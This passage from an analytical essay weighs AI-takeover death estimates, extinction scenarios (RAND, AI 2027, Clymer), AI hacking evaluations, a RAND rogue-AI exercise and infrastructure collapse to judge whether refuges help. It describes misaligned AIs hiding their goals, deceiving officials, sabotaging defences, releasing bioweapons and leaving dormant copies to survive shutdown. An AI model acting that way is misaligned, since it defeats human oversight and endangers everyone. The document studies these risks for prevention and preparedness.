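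If the calculation leaves out trade, industrial expansion would kill a large share of humanity in about 70% of takeovers, compared with Greenblatt's 25%. With a 35% chance of a motive to spare people and a 20% chance that it fails, only 28% of takeovers would spare them from expansion. One reader of the Redwood version accepted the argument's structure but couldn't put the chance that AIs would care even a little, for any reason, above 10 to 15%. At 15%, expansion would kill most people in nearly nine out of ten takeovers.

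Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is far more pessimistic than Greenblatt. *But why would the AI kill us?* argues, much as AISafety.info does, that a truly indifferent AI would kill people by taking the energy they live on. Soares adds that the AI would have a reason to get rid of people in particular, because they have built one superintelligence and might build another. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers collapsed after the car arrived and which still exist because some people like them.

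Christiano agrees that complete indifference would be deadly but doubts that it is likely. In his comment, he wrote that an AI takeover is "reasonably likely to involve billions of deaths", with a probability nearer 50% than 99%. He thinks an AI that kills people because it doesn't care about them at all is less likely than a war between powerful AIs, a weak AI that kills to secure its victory, or an AI whose goals happen to rule out human survival. He thought war between AIs was the most likely cause, because a head start of a few days could decide a war, even though it would make almost no difference to a civilization.

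Soares answers that getting an AI to care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as getting it to fully share human values. He concedes that an AI might well care slightly about something human-like, but he expects such an AI to replace existing people with improved imitations, which he counts as killing them. He also finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain-states and sell them to aliens.

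Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as death, and both sides could be describing much the same future. The rest is about how AIs acquire goals. Christiano thinks an AI's preferences form messily, so they are quite likely to include a trace of concern for the civilization that made it. Soares thinks most possible versions of "caring about humans" leave no room for actual humans once a superintelligence pursues them to the limit. Today's AI models often act as if they care about people, but this can't settle the question, because they learned from human writing and human approval, and Soares doubts that sounding caring is much evidence of what drives them.

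### Levin's all-or-nothing estimate

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin expects superintelligence to kill either very few people or almost everyone. He gives a 29% chance that it causes extinction or leaves a tiny remnant of humanity in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%.

His main reason is that people would fight back desperately if, for example, the oceans were about to boil. They would either beat the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them, so he sees few stable outcomes in which billions die and the AI leaves the rest alone. He also argues that defences tend to hold until they fail completely. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they are overwhelmed, and then deaths can rise more than tenfold. He compares a takeover to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though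 about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

The airliner comparison is weak because everyone on a plane suffers nearly the same impact. People on Earth differ enormously in how exposed they are, which is why Hanson's soft cutoff leaves survivors. The comparison works better for an AI that is hunting people down. Levin's point about resistance is stronger, though it assumes that people would notice the danger in time to act.

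Levin also questions whether an AI would decide what to do by counting the galaxies it stood to lose. He says that when today's AIs defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or knowingly malicious persona. A superintelligence that behaved like that might kill everyone even if doing so greatly harmed it and sparing them would take few resources.

Levin converts his odds into about 89% expected deaths "conditional on takeover", far above Greenblatt's 50%, but the two seem to define takeover differently. Levin's odds imply average deaths of about 33% over all outcomes (29% from near-total killing, plus about half of the 8% he gives to less deadly outcomes that still kill more than 1% of people). Dividing 33% by 89% gives 37%, the combined probability of those two kinds of outcome, so Levin seems to count only them as takeovers. Greenblatt would also count an AI that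 seized all power without killing anyone, which would fall into Levin's remaining 63%. If 20 of those 63 points were bloodless takeovers, counting them would lower Levin's figure to about 58%.

### How much weight the numbers can bear

In *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a survey posted on a forum for effective altruists in December 2025, 12 people estimated the odds of mass loss of life if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. The median was 15%. This is much lower than the other estimates, partly because the question was different and also covered futures in which no takeover happens.

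| Source | Estimate | What it assumes has happened | How it counts deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 25% chance of extinction; 50% of people die on average | Misaligned AIs have seized effectively all power | Uploads who accept their state are alive |
| Christiano's comment | About 50% chance that billions die | An AI takeover | Billions may be far short of everyone |
| Soares | Everyone dies | An AI with no concern for people has the power to do as it likes | Replacement by improved imitations is death |
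| Levin | 89% of people die on average | Apparently, a superintelligence has killed more than 1% of people | Survival in a "zoo" is grouped with extinction |
| *Quick polls on AGI doom* | 15% chance of mass loss of life | Someone has built artificial general intelligence | No exact threshold |

These estimates are all personal judgements. There has never been an AI takeover, so nobody has a track record of predicting one. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the view that people who give odds of doom are "just giving you their gut feeling". Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort", and one reader of the post wondered whether anyone knows enough to put a number on this.

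His estimates have also changed over time. In the 2023 discussion under Soares's post, a commenter who is evidently Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that an AI which took over would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33% likely. He soon lowered the 50% to about a third, and later to 20%. The 2025 post put extinction at 25%. In the comments on it, he raised the chance that expansion kills most people to about 35% and the chance of something like extinction to about 25%. If that last number covers expansion alone, and the other causes stay as they were, total extinction comes to about 33% again. Little new evidence about the motives of a superintelligence had appeared in the meantime, so the changes mostly show how much a careful person's estimate can change on reflection.

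Greenblatt and Levin agree that the exact numbers shouldn't change what most people do, since a takeover would be terrible either way. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to work on preventing a takeover, but how people would die and why others would survive matter a great deal when deciding whether to build a refuge.

### Survival by tolerance and survival by shelter

Greenblatt doesn't discuss refuges that people build for themselves, so their value has to be inferred from his numbers. In most of the futures where people survive, they survive because the AI tolerates them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes the same kind of survival. An AI that is far enough ahead would need few resources to keep humanity alive and guard against any danger people might pose, but it would keep people alive only if it had been left with at least a slight concern for their interests.

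A bunker adds very little to this kind of survival. If the AI leaves the Earth habitable, people can live on the surface. If it overheats the Earth but wants to keep people, it will build the shelters itself. *Quick polls on AGI doom* includes a scenario in which an AI puts about a thousand people in a bunker while the planet is too hot, and their descendants later repopulate the Earth. Those people would survive only because the AI chose to keep them, and it would also decide whether they ever came out.

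A refuge would also be of little use in most of Greenblatt's extinction scenarios. Industrial heat would eventually reach a deep bunker, and an AI that actively wanted to kill or remake people would go looking for them. A refuge could help only if the AI killed everyone in order to win but its later industry would have spared any survivors. Greenblatt's numbers imply that this would happen in about 4% of takeovers (0.85 × 5%). Even then, the refuge would have to avoid detection and pursuit by an AI that had managed to kill everyone else. Its residents would come out into a world that the AI still controlled, and how much such a future would be worth is a separate moral question.

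Shelter is more useful for reducing deaths in catastrophes short of extinction. If a takeover kills 25% of people on average, about 2 billion would die, some of them from weapons that ordinary protection can stop. Greenblatt notes that with many rogue AIs in the world, one of them is more likely to gain from something like a pandemic. He adds that measures which don't prevent a takeover in the long run could still reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts. Masks, air filters and food stores for whole populations might noticeably lower the total in a way that a bunker for 150 people would not, since preventing even 1% of 2 billion deaths would save 20 million people. But the formula P × ΔR × V doesn't count these saved lives, and the survivors might still lose control of the future.

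If Levin is right, shelters would be less useful. Protection could save large numbers of people if the death toll fell between 1% and near-total killing, but only 8% of his outcomes are in that range.

Greenblatt's estimate includes failed attempts only when a later attempt succeeds. It therefore leaves out futures in which AIs kill a great many people trying to take over but never succeed. Refuges are more likely to help in those futures than after a completed takeover, but none of these estimates gives the probability of such futures.

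## Scenario studies of AI-caused extinction

Greenblatt and Levin estimate how many people would die in an AI takeover, but they don't trace how an AI would reach the last survivors. Other writers have tried to work this out, some by examining whether particular weapons could kill everyone and others by writing scenarios that run from today's AI to human extinction. To be convincing, any such scenario has to explain how the people who are hardest to reach would die.

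### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

The most sceptical study is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published at RAND in May 2025. Vermeer describes the project in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too spread out. They then tried to refute this by finding one such scenario. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They did not count a collapse that killed billions but left survivors as extinction.

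The RAND report first considers nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). It examines three ways AI could bring about their use: a government could build AI into its launch decisions, an AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, or an AI could seize control of the weapons. But even an AI that could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably fail to kill everyone, and the survivors might rebuild. People are too scattered for the explosions to hit them all. Burning the places with the most fuel would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

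The team found pathogens harder to dismiss. It judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it infected, and that an AI could spread them quickly around the world. Even so, a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce eight billion people to 4,000, a disease could spare only one person in two million.

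A disease can only kill people it reaches. Suppose a share u of humanity stays isolated, and the disease kills a share l of everyone else. The share left alive is then:

u + (1 − u) × (1 − l)

If l is 99.99% and nobody is isolated, one person in 10,000 survives. If one person in 1,000 is isolated, about 9 million people survive, roughly 8 million of whom were never exposed to the disease. Those 8 million would survive even if l were 100%.

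Vermeer calls isolation the "key limitation" on the pathogen scenario because communities facing a species-ending pandemic would cut themselves off. The AI would have to infect them anyway or kill them in some other way, and it would have to do so after society had collapsed. Vermeer's team expects that once enough people had died, the infrastructure that today's AI runs on would almost certainly shut down. The team couldn't establish whether this scenario is a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

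A refuge has the advantage of being isolated before the disease arrives. But Beckstead's point about remote peoples implies that a refuge would prevent extinction only if no other isolated community survived.

The report suggests that a less lethal pathogen might be enough to cause extinction if the AI also aimed nuclear weapons at surviving population centres. This would seriously threaten towns that had kept the disease out. It would work less well against scattered survivors, since 800,000 people in groups of 50 would make 16,000 groups, more than there are warheads. Like Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, the report also warns that a later catastrophe could kill a small surviving population, a concern that is harder to answer.

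### Why shelter fails against extreme heating

The scenario that came closest to refuting the team's hypothesis was the industrial production of gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. The team thought people could survive ordinary climate change by moving, if necessary to the poles. But Vermeer writes that a quantity of these gases smaller than the world's yearly output of plastic could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", though the team found it unclear what AI would contribute to it.

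A shelter that works against a plague wouldn't protect people from these gases. Epidemics usually end when they run out of people to infect, so the people inside may have to wait only months or years. After a release of the gases, they would have to wait for centuries, far longer than the provisions in Jebari's refuge would last. Filters don't stop heat, and a refuge also has to remove the heat that its residents and machines produce, which takes more power as the surroundings get hotter. A remote location wouldn't help, because the gases would mix through the whole atmosphere.

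The better opportunity to stop the AI comes before the damage is done, because it would need to produce chemicals on a huge scale and hide both the factories and the changing atmosphere from people who monitor them. Vermeer recommends restricting these chemicals, reducing nuclear arsenals and improving pandemic surveillance. These measures are prevention and response, in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' terms. Vermeer's article doesn't propose refuges.

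### The four capabilities

From the three cases, the RAND team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

1. the objective of causing extinction
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to hide what it is doing
4. the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

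They argue that an AI would need all four to succeed. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI with them all, perhaps unintentionally.

The fourth capability matters most to people in a refuge. If the AI depends on human technicians and power-plant workers, killing them disables it, and the survivors face only a plague. If robots can do the maintenance, the AI can keep searching for survivors indefinitely. A refuge is most likely to be decisive against an AI between these extremes, one that can run some machines for a few years and reach easily found survivors but not hidden ones.

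Some routes to extinction may not require the first capability. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts such futures by who intends the killing: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. In the scenario where nobody intends it, robots gain legal rights, take over nearly all work and come to outnumber people as consumers and voters. Solar panels become a more profitable use of land than crops, and pollution that doesn't affect machines gets worse. Most of the remaining people starve or die of other side effects within a few years.

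A refuge would help little in an economy where its residents had almost no money or political influence, because they would still need land, power and clean water. RAND's first condition is therefore convincing for sudden attacks using the three methods the team studied, but not for AI-caused extinction in general.

Critch and Tsimerman also count catastrophes that kill "almost all" people, which matters a great deal for refuges. In their scenario about states, automated drone fleets escalate border disputes into a war that kills almost everyone. In their scenario about institutions, a robotics company at war with governments releases pathogens, and most people die within months. Neither scenario covers what happens to the survivors.

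### Survivors of the first blow

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such risks, thinks the RAND team missed the main danger. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), points out that those who seize power seldom kill everybody, only enough people to end resistance. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about one in 8,000 of the population.

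An AI that gained control this way could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan", if it wanted to. A follow-up comment under the post adds that there would be "no hurry", because the AI would have billions of years. RAND's isolated communities, like the people in a refuge, would avoid the pathogen but remain vulnerable to whoever released it.

One commenter objected that this criticism changes the question the report set out to answer. The RAND team had deliberately considered only techniques that might kill everyone, and losing control of the world doesn't make nuclear weapons any more likely to do that. This is a fair defence of the report, but someone planning a refuge also needs to know about the years after the attack.

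The Observatory's argument depends on the AI's control being permanent, which the Dutch example only weakly supports. The Netherlands was free again within five years, because Germany's enemies were still fighting elsewhere. An AI might hold power far more securely than any human occupier, since it needn't grow old or rely on soldiers who could desert. But if it had taken only part of the world, or still needed human workers, survivors might have a reason to wait.

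### Bunkers and submarines in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the best-known story of a completed takeover, survivors have no such chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues offer the scenario as their best guess at how superhuman AI might develop, though they call the task impossible. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. The leading American company slows down in one ending and races ahead in the other.

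In the "race" ending, researchers at the company find signs that their AI is working against them, but the company carries on because it fears losing its lead over China. The AI builds a successor loyal to itself. By the end of 2027 that successor is advising senior American officials, and it later takes a growing role in the military and in building robot factories. In 2029 it and its Chinese counterpart agree on a joint replacement, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve humanity. Consensus-1 waits because its chance of success rises as its power grows. In 2030, when people have become too much of an obstacle to its expansion, it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons and then sets them off, killing most people within hours.

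The scenario covers refuges in half a sentence, in which the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers, sailors on submarines", are "mopped up by drones". The scenario doesn't explain how the drones find them.

Given what has happened earlier in the story, though, the outcome is believable. An AI that had worked inside the armed forces for two years could know where governments kept their bunkers and how submarines patrolled. Its robot economy already covers large parts of the ocean. A submarine crew would eventually have to come up for food, and Consensus-1 has no rival that could make it call off the search. The story supplies all four of the capabilities that RAND considers necessary:

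| Capability | How it arises in *AI 2027* | What survivors would gain if the AI lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective of extinction | People get in the way of factories and solar panels | The AI might leave them alone |
| Control of physical systems | Governments let AI run weapons programmes and industrial zones | The AI would struggle to attack in the first place |
| Persuasion and concealment | Officials trust the AI's advice, and it hides its goals for years | People might isolate themselves or fight back in time |
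| Operation without people | Robots build more robots and factories | The AI might break down soon after the attack |

The scenario's dates have already moved later. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that one update moved superintelligence to 2034 and gave no date for human extinction. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, published another timelines update in August 2026. A later takeover would give people more time to prepare defences, though it would make little difference to what the drones could do.

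### Whether defences could spoil the attack

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks those defences could be good enough to prevent such a clean victory. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he argues that the scenario lets the leading AI gain almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though cancer and ageing have been cured by 2029. If the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, he writes, the second-strongest should be able to put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

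Buterin bases his argument about disease on R0, the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune. An outbreak dies out if this number stays below 1. He guesses that cleaner air could divide R0 by 4, instant warnings to infected people by 3, and even a crude boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would divide it by 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 for the combined reduction, which he says would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

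Whether measles would stop spreading depends on where in that range the reduction falls. Epidemiologists usually put its R0 at 12 to 18. An 18-fold reduction would bring it to 1 or below, but a 10-fold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so measles would continue to spread. The measures would also have to be in use almost everywhere. Sensors that recognise unfamiliar viruses in the environment might add further protection by alerting people before a disease reached most of the world.

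Buterin hopes that an AI already in a strong position wouldn't risk a biological attack that had a high chance of partly failing, though he doesn't expect people to win a biological war outright. This reasoning favours protecting whole populations over building a few refuges, because a country that could keep most of its engineers, soldiers and power stations working after an attack might deter an AI, while a bunker of 150 people wouldn't.

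He says the defences can succeed only if local authorities that the AI doesn't control run physical security, the AI can't hack all their defences at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. He also admits that his arguments on disease don't cover insect-sized drones or "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules), though he thinks neither would give the AI a sudden, clean victory.

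Kokotajlo answered in comments on a forum copy of the essay, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). In the race ending, nobody learns to make an AI loyal to people, so there is no friendly second-strongest AI to install the filters. The misaligned AIs would develop the defences themselves and could sabotage any that threatened their plans. Another commenter, Abram Demski, made the same point and added that a superintelligence would probably choose a better method of killing than any people can think of.

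Tom Davidson, another commenter, doubts that the sabotage would go unnoticed. If the company asked human experts for their 50 best ideas for defence and the AI had missed an excellent one, that would be evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could fund plenty of showy defensive projects and neglect only the ones that would stop it. People already disagree about which projects matter most, so a few suspicious employees wouldn't persuade the others. He concedes that the situation would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and insisted on defences.

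The sabotage argument is strong for anything that people would need an advanced AI to design or operate, such as a wearable device that makes its own vaccines. It is much weaker for simple equipment that people install before any AI can interfere. An air filter made this year has no software to hack, and its owner can test it. Kokotajlo agrees that slower AI progress would leave more room for defensive technology. Getting people to install it is still difficult. Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, notes in the same discussion that even Covid-19 didn't lead to massive investment in defences against the next threat.

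Another commenter, Viliam, expects fewer than 1% of people to be prepared and argues that survivors hidden in a bunker wouldn't trouble the AI. But even 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, far more than the few thousand in Vermeer's account. A group that size could be more than enough to keep the species alive even if it had no effect on the AI's hold on power, as long as the AI didn't bother to kill them.

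Kokotajlo also says that real events would probably be less "clean" than *AI 2027*, partly because the story had to be short and simple, and could look more like a messy war. He still expects people to lose, because those who survived the first strike would still have to win the war. Even if France's power grid resisted every cyberattack, for example, France would have to defeat an army of robots from the world's two largest economies. Refuges would be much more useful in a messy war than in a sudden massacre, because people would have time to get inside.

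### Clymer's survivors

In another story of this kind, Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years*, 3% of people remain after an AI called U3 releases engineered organisms. Isolation keeps many people alive, but the AI still decides what happens to them. Clymer, an AI safety researcher, calls the story his worst nightmare, not a prediction.

The survivors live alone or in small groups. Many have managed to filter their air but are starving, so they leave their homes to look for food that isn't contaminated. U3's human soldiers search ghost towns and attics and load people in protective suits onto trucks.

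U3 could later kill all the survivors, but it has kept "a grain of morality" and builds them glass domes with gardens and robot servants. The domes also protect them from the dangerous organisms and rising heat outside. Some people learn to enjoy life again, while others feel they live in a zoo. They watch rockets leave for purposes nobody explains to them.

By RAND's definition, this is not close to extinction. Three per cent of humanity is about 240 million people, roughly 300 times as many as would survive the 99.99% lethal disease. But they rebuild nothing of their own and have no influence over the future, so their survival adds nothing to R in the formula P × ΔR × V. They live because U3 is willing to give up a small amount of its resources for them, much as Greenblatt expects in many takeovers.

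One reader of Clymer's story objected that 3% of the population couldn't maintain the industry U3 depends on, so U3 would soon stop working. This objection concerns RAND's fourth condition. In the story, U3 avoids this failure by preparing bases in advance and using human recruits until robots can replace them. If that had taken longer than U3 planned for, the starving survivors might have outlived it.

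### Possible routes and missing probabilities

A detailed scenario can show whether a route to extinction is coherent and, if it isn't, where it fails. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, a few pages long, in which misaligned AIs win the trust of governments but fail to take over. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to specify who builds the defensive tools and when. This is a good test, and *AI 2027*'s half-sentence on bunkers would also benefit from being worked out in that much detail.

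Adding detail to a scenario also makes it more persuasive but less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has an 11% chance. Extinction could still be likely, because many other sequences could end the same way. To turn scenarios into a probability, someone would have to list all the routes, including those only a superintelligence would think of, and estimate the probability of every step. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give a number for similar reasons. They argue that each step needs its own evidence, and that blocking one route is weak evidence about the overall risk until someone has examined the alternatives.

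Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 at between 0 and 10%. Vermeer and his RAND colleagues also doubted that such figures were much use for policy. They examined in detail three ways AI might cause extinction and found no conclusive route through two of them, but that doesn't show that no route exists. The Observatory criticises them for giving no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to those three.

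Identifying the necessary conditions for AI-caused extinction is more useful than describing scenarios or estimating probabilities, because people can check some of those conditions. For example, whether an AI can operate without human maintainers depends partly on how long power stations and data centres keep running without staff. Engineers can study that today without knowing what a superintelligence would want.

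## Exercises and engineering studies of lesser AI-driven collapse

If AI brought down infrastructure without taking control of the world, survivors would have to live without electricity and industry, but no AI would be hunting them.

### What AI can do to networks now

AI models can already break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that these two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, the hardest simulated network the institute has built, in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, had failed every time.

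Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, describes Zero Energy as the IT network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. Experts spent five months building it with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and did not deliberately leave a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

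The models had some help. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from doing such work. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing security team is probably the most important of these differences for judging the risk from a rogue AI, because an alert defender could notice the intruder and remove it. Safeguards might stop a criminal who uses the public version, but they offer little protection if the AI itself is misaligned.

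A national grid also differs from a company's IT network because it depends on operational technology, the industrial controllers that open circuit breakers and run turbines. The AI Security Institute tests attacks on these systems in a separate simulated range called Cooling Tower. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it, but the institute noted that the model got stuck on the IT sections, so the failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. A later version completed the range. That is a warning sign, but the range simulates only one site, while a country's grid has thousands of substations with different equipment and owners, and staff can operate some of the equipment by hand.

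In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Engineers restored it within hours, partly by driving to substations and closing the breakers manually. To cause a collapse, an AI would have to black out most of the world's large grids and keep them down for months.

Nobody has shown that an AI can do that. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports tests of the model on real software and hardware, with success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. The model solved none of the "elite" challenges. But many real organisations are easier to break into than those challenges. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes authorised test attacks by the US government's cybersecurity agency on two critical infrastructure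 organisations. The testers gained deep control of both networks, and only one organisation detected and contained the initial break-in.

Past attackers have rarely turned such access into lasting national damage. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that the main constraint has been a shortage of human experts, and that AI will ease it. This is the best reason to take seriously a jump from attacks on one company to attacks on many grids. An AI that can copy itself might be able to attack a thousand targets at once, which is impossible for an attacker who needs a skilled team for each one.

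The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, but so far none has exploited a new weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Ordinary precautions therefore still help. But the agency expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*) and wants organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

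### RAND's "Robot Insurgency"

In 2025 RAND ran an exercise to find out what American officials would do if such an attack succeeded. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the same scenario, each with different people. The participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A RAND facilitator played the national security adviser.

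The four groups had 11 to 14 members each, 50 in all. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials were in the final run, which had no analysts.

In the first half, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. There are reports of similar attacks worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second half, a week later, participants learn that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents. The agents have spread through networks around the world and begun to take over factories, and their motives are unknown.

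Participants struggled most with deciding who was behind the attack, because the best response to one culprit could be a disastrous response to another:

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move forces to pre-empt China elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired partner |
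| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly, before the AI spreads further | Essential partner |

It would be very hard to mobilise against China while asking it to help shut down networks. Participants also favoured more aggressive action because they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. A wrong guess could therefore turn an infrastructure failure into a war between nuclear powers, which would be much worse for survivors than the blackout.

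Participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. In the second half, every group also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, because the existing systems might be beyond recovery. One group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that officials would need to organise any of this.

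They disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some wanted civilians to help, as in civil defence, perhaps even by destroying potentially dangerous machines. Others thought that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the attack into the scenario and deliberately emphasised loss of control. It is better evidence of gaps in government preparedness, since people with long experience of national security could not say which systems to switch off, how to do it, or how to talk to each other afterwards. Attribution might also be harder in a real attack, because a capable AI could plant evidence that pointed to China, whereas the facilitators told participants the answer after a week. The scenario also ended before anyone would have run out of food.

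### Collapse caused by countermeasures

People's response to the AI might cause much of the damage. Every group in the RAND exercise wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, and in the second half participants considered steps as severe as electromagnetic pulse weapons. In a November 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer warned that electromagnetic pulses or a global internet shutdown could themselves cause widespread damage.

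Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, lists five things that an out-of-control AI needs to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Modern societies need nearly all of these too. The paper sorts responses into three levels of severity. Mild responses involve closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, and moderate ones involve shutting down networks and computing. In the most severe, a government shuts down power and production, accepting catastrophic harm to its own people to prevent something worse.

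A shutdown of that kind could last much longer than an ordinary blackout. Gruetzemacher warns that the AI may have left dormant copies on devices around the world, so restoring power before they are gone could revive it. It would be very hard to prove that no copy remained. Officials might have to choose between restoring power with a small chance of reviving the AI and keeping it off for another month while people die for lack of clean water.

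Gruetzemacher argues from this that resilience could also help prevent an AI takeover. Leaders who know that a shutdown would do manageable harm are more likely to order one in time, and an AI that expects them to do so has less reason to attempt a takeover. In terms of the formula P × ΔR × V, food stores and backup power would then lower P for a completed takeover as well as help people recover from a collapse. Refuges can do very little to lower that P.

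The argument about leaders is convincing, since a president who expects mass starvation will hesitate to cut the power, but the argument about deterrence assumes an AI that isn't already confident of winning. Making shutdowns easier also adds to the risk that leaders will order one on a false alarm. The participants who spent half the exercise not knowing who had attacked them could easily have made that mistake.

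### Water, health and food without industry

A long blackout would affect water first. Electric pumps fill the tanks that supply most cities, and the tanks often hold only enough water for a day or two of normal use. Treatment plants also need power, along with regular deliveries of chemicals. When sewage pumps stop as well, people who drink from rivers and ponds are likely to catch diseases that water treatment had almost eliminated.

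Hospital generators usually have only enough fuel for days. Patients on ventilators and dialysis would be at risk almost immediately, and people with diabetes would be too as insulin stocks ran out or spoiled. Drug factories would also stop, which is why Gruetzemacher lists medicine supplies as a priority alongside food and electricity.

Hurricane Maria destroyed Puerto Rico's grid in September 2017, and it took about eleven months to reconnect nearly everyone. A study that the island's government commissioned from George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in roughly the first five months, about one in 1,100 residents. Some people died in the storm itself, and others died because they had lost power or medical care. Puerto Rico is a partial example of collapse because ships and aircraft kept bringing in fuel, food and generators, and no such aid would arrive in a worldwide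 collapse.

In such a collapse, hunger would probably become the largest danger. Modern farms depend on diesel for tractors, electricity for irrigation pumps, and factories for fertiliser and pesticides. In *The fragile state of industrial agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers, Denkenberger and colleagues (2024) estimated how much the world's harvests would shrink if a global loss of electrical infrastructure cut off these supplies. They thought solar storms, high-altitude nuclear explosions, pandemics or cyberattacks might cause such a loss.

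They fitted a statistical model, known as a generalised linear model, to yields of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat around the world. The model estimates how yields vary with growing conditions and with inputs such as fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery. They then reduced the inputs and calculated what each place would produce. They did this for two phases:

| Phase | What farmers still have | Fall in yield, depending on the crop |
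|---|---|---|
| The first year | Rationed stocks of fertiliser, pesticides and fuel | 15–37% |
| Later years | No stocks left | 35–48% |

Losses could reach 75% in parts of Europe, the Americas, India, China and Indonesia, but would be much smaller in most African countries because farmers there use fewer industrial inputs today.

A fall of 35 to 48% leaves 52 to 65% of current production. Cassidy and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Redefining agricultural yields* that people directly eat about 55% of the calories in the world's crops, and that most of the rest goes to animals and fuel. If the four crops are typical, and if people ate the grain that now goes to livestock, there might in theory be just about enough food for everyone.

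Getting the grain to people would be much harder, because it would be concentrated in farming regions while billions of people live in cities, and the lorries would have no fuel. Countries that import their food would run short even if their own farms barely suffered. Many cities could therefore starve even if the global average food supply were enough to survive on.

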